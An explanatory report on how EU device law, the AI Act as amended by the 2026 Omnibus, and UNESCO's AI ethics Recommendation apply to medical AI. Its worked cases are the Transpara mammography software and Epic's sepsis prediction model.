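# Medical AI under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

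## The device rules, the AI Act and the UNESCO Recommendation

Medical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients, or to organise their care. In the European Union, it falls under two sets of laws. The older set, the device rules, comprises the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR, 2017/746), which cover products from crutches to blood tests. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also applies. It covers AI in nearly every sector and treats most medical AI as high-risk. The 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation) from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, calls for similar protections but is not legally binding.

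The legal requirements for a program depend more on its use than on its technology. Some programs mark suspicious areas on mammograms. Others warn ward staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, or rank the people waiting in an emergency department. Hospitals also use chat assistants and software that writes up consultations, and researchers are working on software that estimates what an unconscious patient would choose. All of these are commonly called medical AI, but they can fall under very different legal rules, and both the company that sells a product and the hospital that uses it need to know which rules apply.

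### What the device rules do

The device rules set conditions a product must meet before it can be sold in the EU, and duties that continue after the sale. According to EUPATI's guide for patients, *The European Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (MDR)*, the MDR governs a device's whole life, from design and clinical investigation to production and distribution.

A product, including software, falls under the MDR if it has a medical purpose. Article 2 of the MDR (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017) lists the purposes that count, including the diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, prognosis and treatment of disease, the treatment of an injury or compensation for a disability, and the investigation or replacement of part of the anatomy. Medicines are excluded because a device does not achieve its main effect by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, according to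 *Medical devices* on the Luxembourg government's health portal, santesecu.public.lu. The IVDR covers products, also including software, that provide information by examining specimens such as blood or tissue outside the body.

The MDR's definition of a medical device includes software, so a program can be a device without any hardware. Whether it is one depends on whether the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. A model sold to forecast which patients on a ward will deteriorate has a medical purpose, while a model that forecasts how many beds the ward will need next week does not, even if the two use much the same mathematics. Manufacturers therefore have some control over their legal position, but promotional claims also count as evidence of intended purpose, so a cautious label does not help a company whose sales brochure promises diagnosis.

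Medical devices fall into four risk classes (I, IIa, IIb and III) based on their intended use and the danger they carry. Crutches belong to class I, hearing aids to IIa, condoms to IIb and breast implants to III. The IVDR classifies diagnostic tests separately, from class A, which includes general laboratory equipment, to class D, which includes tests that screen donated blood for HIV.

A product's class determines who carries out the conformity assessment, the check before sale of whether the product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer assesses most class I devices alone. For devices in class IIa or higher, and diagnostic tests in class B or higher, a notified body must take part. This is an independent organisation that a member state designates for the work and the manufacturer pays. It examines the company's quality management and, to a depth that depends on the class, the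 technical and clinical evidence for the device. If the evidence is satisfactory, it issues a certificate.

The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the EU. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product complies with the law. The EU has no agency that approves devices individually, as the Food and Drug Administration does for many devices in the United States, so the quality of the system depends largely on the notified bodies.

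### The AI Act's levels of risk

The AI Act borrows much of this machinery, including conformity assessments, notified bodies and the CE mark, and applies it to a different set of dangers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (the Omnibus), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists these dangers in recital 37: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. According to that recital, the Act complements the EU's product laws without duplicating them. Yet recital 5 provides for a procedure to limit the Act's duties where a product law already gives equivalent protection, partly to avoid "duplications". How much the Act and the product laws overlap is still disputed, particularly for medical devices.

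Only an "AI system" comes under these rules. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, describes it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Machine learning easily meets this definition. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* make clear that older expert systems that reason from rules written by specialists can meet it too. Plenty of hospital software does not, such as a program that only stores records.

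The European Commission's *AI Act* page draws the Act's four levels of risk as a pyramid. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems, the second level, are lawful, but their makers must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Commission's medical example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The third level requires transparency, so a chatbot's users must be told that they are not talking to a person. The bottom level covers minimal-risk systems, for which the Act creates no specific obligations. When drafting the proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would belong there. The middle levels can overlap, so a high-risk system that talks to patients must meet both sets of requirements.

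The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes by which a system becomes high-risk. The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law on that product requires an outside check. A safety component is a part that serves to prevent or reduce danger, or whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. Some listed systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk of harm. Medical devices mostly become high-risk through the product route, but a hospital can also use AI for a purpose listed in Annex III.

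Annex I lists the product laws relevant to the product route in two sections. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products under the laws in Section B, and those laws are themselves meant to impose the duties on makers. The device rules are in Section A. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and a pending proposal would do the same for medical devices.

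Classification as a high-risk AI system under the AI Act does not change a device's risk class under the device rules. The consultancy OpenRegulatory draws this point in *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) from the European Commission's joint FAQ on the two sets of rules, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). Most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk AI systems. A class IIa program can therefore be a high-risk AI system and still be in the MDR's second-lowest risk class.

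### Providers and deployers

The AI Act's duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for the system. A deployer uses the system professionally. If a company sells sepsis software to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The manufacturer under the device rules will normally also be the provider under the AI Act.

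Article 3's definition of "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. A hospital that builds a prediction model and runs it on its own wards under its own name is therefore both provider and deployer, and takes on the provider's heavier duties. A patient who consults an app at home is neither, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

As under the device rules, classification under the AI Act depends largely on intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, anyone classifying software must establish whether it is an AI system and what purpose its provider has given it before turning to Annex I or Annex III.

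### When the duties apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. According to the EU's Official Journal, the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026. It was published there on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date the two institutions adopted the Omnibus, but the Official Journal records their votes in June.

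Lawmakers delayed the rules because the tools for compliance were not ready. Many member states were late in setting up authorities, and the standards were later still. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and a maker who follows it is presumed to comply with the law it covers. Without one, each company has to decide for itself what, for example, sufficient accuracy means, and then defend its answer. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's note. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The Omnibus fixes the new dates whether or not the other standards are ready.

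The table combines the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with further deadlines from the Omnibus that matter for medical AI.

| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, rules on AI literacy and the first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models apply |
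| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties apply and enforcement begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws make AI Act duties redundant |
| **2 December 2027** | **High-risk duties apply to listed uses (Annex III)** |
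| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| **2 August 2028** | **High-risk duties apply to regulated products, including medical devices (Annex I)** |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply, even if they were on the market before the duties began |

A high-risk system that reaches the market before the high-risk duties apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit by then may go on selling the same type and model. A mammogram reader that a clinic first buys in July 2028 could therefore remain on sale for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Because software is updated often, the length of the exemption will depend on what counts as a significant change, but Article 3 defines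 only the similar term "substantial modification". It also does not define "public authority", so it is open to dispute whether a state-run hospital must have compliant systems by 2030. The Commission's FAQ still gives older dates for these transitional rules, but the dates in the Omnibus override them.

Meanwhile, the device rules apply in full. A diagnostic program that a hospital buys today should carry a CE mark, backed by a notified body's certificate for the higher device classes. The hospital cannot yet demand evidence under the AI Act on AI-specific points, such as how the provider examined its training data for bias.

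### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its member states, adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. It sets out values, principles and policy proposals, mostly for governments to carry out, and health is one of its subjects. It is not legally binding on states, and companies and hospitals have no duties under it unless a national legislature creates them. An EU regulation is law in every member state from the day it applies, without any national act. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the legal scholar Smuha contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most of the world's efforts to govern AI. The Recommendation is one of these, but it has the advantage of wider reach, since UNESCO had 193 member states when it adopted the text and the EU has 27.

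### A hard case for both instruments

A decision surrogate is software that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose. Its estimate may inform or replace the judgment of the relative or other person who represents the patient.

Ahmad (2025) reports in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that no hospital uses such software in routine care. The question it would help answer may be whether to resuscitate someone, and a wrong answer can end a life that the patient wanted to continue. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that in many of these cases no option is medically superior. The choice then depends on how the patient would weigh, for instance, a longer life against a more comfortable one.

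An AI surrogate that predicts a patient's wishes fits awkwardly with the device rules. The MDR's list of medical purposes includes predicting disease, but a wish to avoid a ventilator is not a disease. If a decision surrogate is not a medical device, it probably cannot qualify as high-risk through the product route, however grave the consequences of an error. It would then be high-risk only if it fell under Annex III. Ahmad places AI surrogates among "high-risk decision systems" and urges regulators to align with both the AI Act and the Recommendation. The ethical point is easy to accept, but the classification skips a legal step, because high-risk status under the Act depends on Article 6 and not on the gravity of the decision alone.

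The Recommendation has no such threshold. It can apply to a decision surrogate whether or not a patient's wish counts as a medical matter, but the patient's family could not sue under it.

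## Software that reads mammograms: how a medical device becomes high-risk

Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, searches mammograms for signs of breast cancer. It marks and scores suspicious regions, and scores the whole examination for the likelihood of cancer. Screening programmes across Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram, so software that can do part of the reading appeals to health services short of radiologists. ScreenPoint Medical (2025) puts take-up at roughly 65% of Danish screening programmes, 40% of Swedish regions and a third of Spain's screened population.

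Transpara meets the AI Act's test for a high-risk AI system, but most of the reasoning that leads there takes place under the MDR.

### From intended purpose to medical device

The first question is what the maker intends the software to do. *DEVICE: Transpara*, an entry in the American device register AccessGUDID, describes Transpara as a reading aid for physicians to use while interpreting screening mammograms, who should not manage a patient on its output alone. The European purpose is wider. According to ScreenPoint Medical's description of its CE marking, a clinic may also use Transpara as an independent second reader or to organise its workflow. Where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, the software may replace part of the second one's work.

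All of these uses contribute to diagnosis, one of the purposes in Article 2 of the MDR, so Transpara is a medical device. The MDR applies rather than the IVDR because the software works on X-ray images, not data from blood or tissue samples. Transpara is also an AI system. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study that ran Transpara on past mammograms, describes version 1.7.0 as a software-only device based on deep convolutional neural networks, a form of machine learning suited to images.

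### Rule 11 and the device's class

Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the MDR, classifies software mainly by the harm that could result from decisions it informs. The table gives the rule's thresholds. The first three rows follow the rule's text as reproduced on the website Lexaris, and the others follow OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11*, which explains the official guidance on software.

| What the software does | MDR class |
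|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Informs such decisions, where they may lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery | IIb |
| Informs such decisions, where they may lead to death or an irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Monitors physiological processes | IIa |
| Monitors vital parameters whose variation could put the patient in immediate danger | IIb |
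| Any other medical device software | I |

OpenRegulatory describes the category in the last row as small and residual, since most software that qualifies as a medical device falls in class IIa or higher.

Transpara is in class IIb, according to beudamed's *Transpara*, a third-party copy of an entry in the EU's device database that covers versions 1.7.3 and 1.7.4. The distributor Incepto Medical names DEKRA Certification, in the Netherlands, as the notified body. A strict reader of Rule 11 might expect class III, because a missed cancer can kill. One possible justification for class IIb is that a radiologist normally looks at the images too, and a woman recalled by the clinic will have further tests before anyone treats her.

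According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the Berlin company Vara has a class IIb certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without any radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each remaining examination, and a monitoring system returns a clinic to full human reading if cancer detection or recall rates move outside set limits. Software that only helps radiologists read mammograms is in the same device class, because Rule 11 is based on the possible consequences of a decision and has no threshold for autonomy.

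Earlier versions of Transpara were in a lower class. Beudamed lists versions 1.7.0 and 1.7.1 as class IIa under the Medical Devices Directive, which the MDR replaced. *Regulatory information* from NICE, the British body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, gives the same class for version 1.6.0. The directive had no equivalent of Rule 11, so the change of law probably explains the higher class better than any change in the software.

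### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions, and a system must meet both:

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or its maker intends it as a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires a third party to assess the product's conformity before sale.

Transpara meets the first condition because it is a medical device in its own right and the MDR is listed in Annex I. It meets the second because it is a class IIb device, which a notified body must assess. It is therefore high-risk by the product route, but the resulting duties do not apply until 2 August 2028.

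For other devices, a table in MDCG 2025-6, the joint FAQ on the device rules and the AI Act, links device class to high-risk status. Two groups of member-state representatives, the AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, endorsed the FAQ in June 2025. The FAQ is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the two laws. The table below reproduces the content of the FAQ's table.

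| Device | Notified body involved? | Conditions of Article 6(1) fulfilled? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I: not sterile, no measuring function, not a reusable surgical instrument | No | No |
| MDR class I: sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
| MDR class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI: products without a medical purpose, such as dermal fillers | Yes, except non-invasive products in class I | Yes, with the same exception |
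| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class B, C or D | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a health institution makes and uses in-house under Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR | No | No |

The two right-hand columns match in every row because the table covers only the second condition. It applies only to AI that is either the device itself or a safety component of it. A class IIb scanner can contain AI that is neither, and that AI is not high-risk despite the "yes" in the third row.

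According to MDCG 2025-6, a device's class under the MDR determines whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, not the other way round, so the manufacturer has to finish the MDR classification first. The AI Act's bans in Article 5 and transparency duties in Article 50 apply whatever the device's class.

Because of this dependence, ordinary class I software has none of the high-risk duties, while class IIa software has the same duties as a class III device. Lawmakers can also shrink or enlarge the AI Act's high-risk category without amending the Act. If they changed Rule 11 so that more software fell into class I, as the Commission has proposed, that software would no longer be high-risk under the product route.

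Suppose a university hospital trains its own mammogram reader and uses it only on its own patients. If the software meets the conditions for in-house devices in Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation, no notified body has to assess it, so it is not high-risk by the product route. The hospital is still its provider under the AI Act, but a provider's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. A commercial product with the same function, and perhaps better evidence behind it, would have to meet all of those duties. MDCG 2025-6 cites the inherent risks of in-house devices and promises further guidance on the requirements in-house AI should meet.

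### Safety components inside a scanner

Transpara is separate software, but manufacturers also build AI into mammography machines. Such a feature usually has no regulatory status of its own. It becomes high-risk only if it is a safety component of the machine, and the Omnibus changed the meaning of that term.

Article 3(14) originally defined a safety component as one that has a safety function or whose failure would be dangerous, but it did not explain "safety function". The amended definition keeps both alternatives and specifies that a component has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. The European Union's legislators wrote in recital 7 of the Omnibus that they changed the definition because providers could not tell whether their systems qualified, and because the high-risk category risked growing beyond what the dangers justified.

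Three new paragraphs in Article 6 mark out the limits:

- Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
- Article 6(1c) concerns the second condition of Article 6(1). A product does not meet it if the only reason for the outside check is a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

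A scheduling feature in a mammography machine predicts how long each examination will take and arranges the day's appointments. Its purpose is efficiency, and if it fails, women wait longer and staff go home late. Article 6(1a) excludes it, and Article 6(1b) does not reverse that, so it does not meet the first condition. It meets the second, because the machine still needs a notified body, but without the first it is not high-risk. The result could change if the manufacturer added a function that moved women with worrying symptoms up the list, because errors could then delay a diagnosis and the feature would no longer serve only efficiency.

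A dose-control feature, by contrast, sets the X-ray exposure according to the thickness and density of the breast. If the manufacturer presents it as a way to keep radiation low, its intended purpose is to prevent harm and it has a safety function. If the manufacturer presents it as a way to get sharper pictures, it is still a safety component under Article 6(1b) because a malfunction could give a woman too much radiation, even though Article 6(1a) might seem to exclude it as performance optimisation. The manufacturer's wording therefore matters less here than in deciding whether software is a medical device.

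The second condition is easily met for dose control. The MDR rule for X-ray equipment, which Lexaris prints just before Rule 11, puts diagnostic machines that emit ionising radiation in class IIb, along with any device that controls them or directly influences their performance. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, gives the general principle that software that drives a device takes that device's class, while independent software is classified on its own. Dose-control software sold separately would therefore be a class IIb product that needs certification, and it would be high-risk whether treated as a component or as a device.

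The amendment changes almost nothing for Transpara. It narrows the term "safety component", but a program that is itself a medical device meets the first condition without being a component of anything. Article 6(1a) only determines what counts as a safety component, so its provision on service efficiency does not help Transpara, even though one of the program's European uses is to optimise workflow. The amendment helps manufacturers of scanners, infusion pumps and other equipment with minor AI features, but does little for companies whose whole product is diagnostic software.

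### The Commission's draft guidelines

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidance on how to apply Article 6(1) to all the product laws in Annex I. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quotes the pre-Omnibus definition of "safety component". However, its reading of "safety function" is nearly identical to the wording the Omnibus added to the Act, so the draft is less outdated than the old definition suggests.

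The draft is most useful on the second alternative, failure that endangers people. Failure includes false negatives, false positives, loss of function, delays and gradual decline in performance (drift). Harm to health includes psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. A purely theoretical chance of failure is not enough, nor is inconvenience, financial loss or a minor drop in service.

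One of its examples closely resembles the two scanner features. AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently may be a safety component because a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire, even though saving energy is not a safety function. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, since a fault would leave the house cold or increase the heating bill.

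None of the draft's worked examples of safety components is a medical device. They come from robot cells, pressure equipment, lifts, trains, cars and farm machinery, so for now a scanner maker has to argue by analogy from products such as gas boilers. The European Commission describes the draft as a general method for every sector and adds that more detailed guidance for particular sectors "may be developed". In June 2025 the joint FAQ had already left the meaning of "safety component" to these guidelines, so medical device makers are now waiting for guidance a second time.

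The May text is a consultation draft, which the Commission intended to replace with a final version after considering the responses. Its examples matter only if the final version keeps them. Parts of the draft needed revision anyway, because it treats machinery as a Section A product and the Omnibus has changed that classification.

### The clinical evidence and the law that requires it

The duty to produce clinical evidence for software that reads mammograms comes from the MDR. High-risk status under the AI Act does not show that the software finds more cancers. According to MDCG 2025-6, a manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation to show that the device is safe, performs as intended and, where applicable, benefits patients. For some devices this means a clinical investigation, a study on human subjects. The AI Act never uses the term "clinical evaluation", but it requires tests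 of accuracy and robustness against measures and thresholds that the provider has set in advance. A program could do well in such tests on stored images and still fail in a clinic, for instance because radiologists trust its marks too readily.

The strongest evidence for Transpara is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), run within Sweden's national screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to one of two groups and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists.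 The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* reports that its developers had trained, validated and tested it on more than 200,000 scans.

The researchers published their results in three stages. The first covered 80,033 women and served mainly as a safety check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 with standard reading. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

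The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection in the full trial population was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). It also reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published this result in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's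 *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cases against 93.

The trial did not establish a fall in interval cancers, although several reports announced one of 12%. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a sizeable fall to a modest rise. The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was no worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it passed. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) also calls the 12% difference nonsignificant. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly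 clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The position paper adds that most of the extra cancers found were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and it interprets this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

The trial tested the software only with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. According to AJMC, an American journal on managed care, lead author Jessie Gommers said the results do not support replacing radiologists, though they may justify using AI to ease the pressure on them. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that the trial tested only version 1.7.0. That version has class IIa status under the old directive, and the class IIb entry covers later versions. ScreenPoint can rely on MASAI for later versions only if it can show that its updates have not changed how the software performs.

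In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, researchers replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found that cancer detection was no worse. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study of screening in which a single radiologist reads each mammogram, detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled these two studies with MASAI but advised readers not to use the combined figure, because the studies addressed different questions.

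Few manufacturers of diagnostic software have a trial like MASAI, and the MDR does not require one. Transpara was already on sale with a CE mark when the Swedish researchers used it. MDCG 2025-6 lets manufacturers choose their validation methods, as long as the evidence supports their claims. Vara's case shows how far that freedom extends. The company bases its certificate for unaided reading on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without. But the radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the software and read every mammogram, so, as The Next Web points out, the study did not test the use that the certificate now permits.

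## Software that warns of sepsis: what the maker must do

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores every patient in a hospital for the risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis.

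Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's own figures ran from 0.77 to 0.83, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary by NHLBI, the American research institute that supported the study. An alarm is most useful when doctors have not yet acted, but the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

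Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which are too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor was another likely cause. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards adds little information.

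### What later evaluations found

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors. Version 2 combines many decision trees, and each health system can train it further on data from its own past patients. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

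Three evaluations of version 2 appeared in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it in live use at four US health systems. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it at the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also used scores hidden from clinicians, from three Boston-area hospitals that had not trained the model on their own data.

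| Evaluation | Version and sample | AUC | Flagged cases that were sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | Version 1, 38,455 stays | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Version 1, 227,091 encounters | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Version 2, same encounters | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Version 2, 198,494 encounters | 0.85–0.94 | 11% |
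| Tuttle and colleagues, per patient | Version 2, 31,951 stays | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, per prediction | Version 2, same stays | 0.62 | 4% |

The percentages in the last column are only roughly comparable, because they depend on the score that triggers an alert, and the studies set that score differently. But the improvement from version 1 to version 2 is real, because Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients and version 2 did better at every site.

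Version 2's performance remains harder to judge. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for Medicare's hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. When they kept only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, an early sign that a doctor is worried, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A similar check at the four health systems, using the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03.

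Tuttle and colleagues instead changed the unit of counting from the patient to the prediction. In the usual per-patient method, a researcher takes the highest score in the hours before sepsis began, or of the whole stay if it never did. This discards false alarms that sounded long before the illness. In the per-prediction method, the researcher checks at each hour of the stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Counting this way raised the number of false alerts for every true one from six to 24. Many hospitals mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds, and when the researchers simulated that, the AUC dropped to 0.53, close to guessing.

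None of these studies shows whether the alarm saves lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design theirs to measure deaths, and patients could not benefit from scores that were calculated without alerting staff.

### Risk management (Article 9)

A sepsis alarm sold in the EU would be a medical device in class IIa or higher, and therefore high-risk by the product route. From 2 August 2028, its maker must meet the AI Act's duties for providers as well as the device rules. OpenRegulatory says the maker can use one quality system and one technical file for both, but must extend them wherever the Act adds requirements.

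The device rules already require the maker to identify hazards, reduce them and keep reviewing them for as long as the device is in use. For a sepsis alarm, the obvious hazards are a missed case, a late warning and so many false warnings that nurses stop responding. Article 9 of the AI Act requires much the same process and lets the maker combine the two. MDCG 2025-6 lists risks to fundamental rights, data bias and system robustness among the Act's additions. The maker must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

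Article 9 is more specific about testing than the device rules. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, paragraph 8 requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The maker must therefore decide what counts as a pass before running the tests.

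This would probably not have stopped Epic's first model. Epic had tested it and got respectable results, but the tests used a poor definition of sepsis, and a maker can still choose a poor definition in advance. Article 9 would have been more useful against the flood of alerts. It requires the maker to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it is easy to foresee that busy staff will mute or ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

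### Data quality (Article 10)

Under the device rules, the clinical data used to evaluate a device must be reliable and represent its intended patients. Article 10 of the AI Act also requires the model's training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These data must reflect the setting in which the system will be used.

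Article 10(2) requires the maker's data practices to cover "the formulation of assumptions" about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". In the Epic case, the maker would have to set out and defend the assumption that a billing code for sepsis, which represents a hospital's claim for payment, marks the onset of the illness. Of all the duties that apply before sale, this one would have had the best chance of exposing the flaw, but only if the reviewer knew enough about sepsis to object.

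The duty to use data that matches the setting would also have mattered. Across the four health systems, the score at which version 2 caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, and the model performed worse at the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals. A maker that had trained and tested its model only on community hospitals could not have assumed it would perform as well in a referral centre.

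Article 10 also requires the maker to look for bias "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Sepsis alarms are prone to this because the research definition counts a patient as septic partly because a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it helps create the evidence that it was correct, and a model retrained on such records learns from its own alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their accuracy figures, although sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

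### Sensitive data and the search for bias (Article 4a)

To check whether an alarm works equally well for different ethnic groups, its maker needs to know patients' ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health. A maker may have a legal basis for training on patients' blood results but not for recording their ethnicity. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the Omnibus inserted in place of the narrower Article 10(5), provides the missing legal basis.

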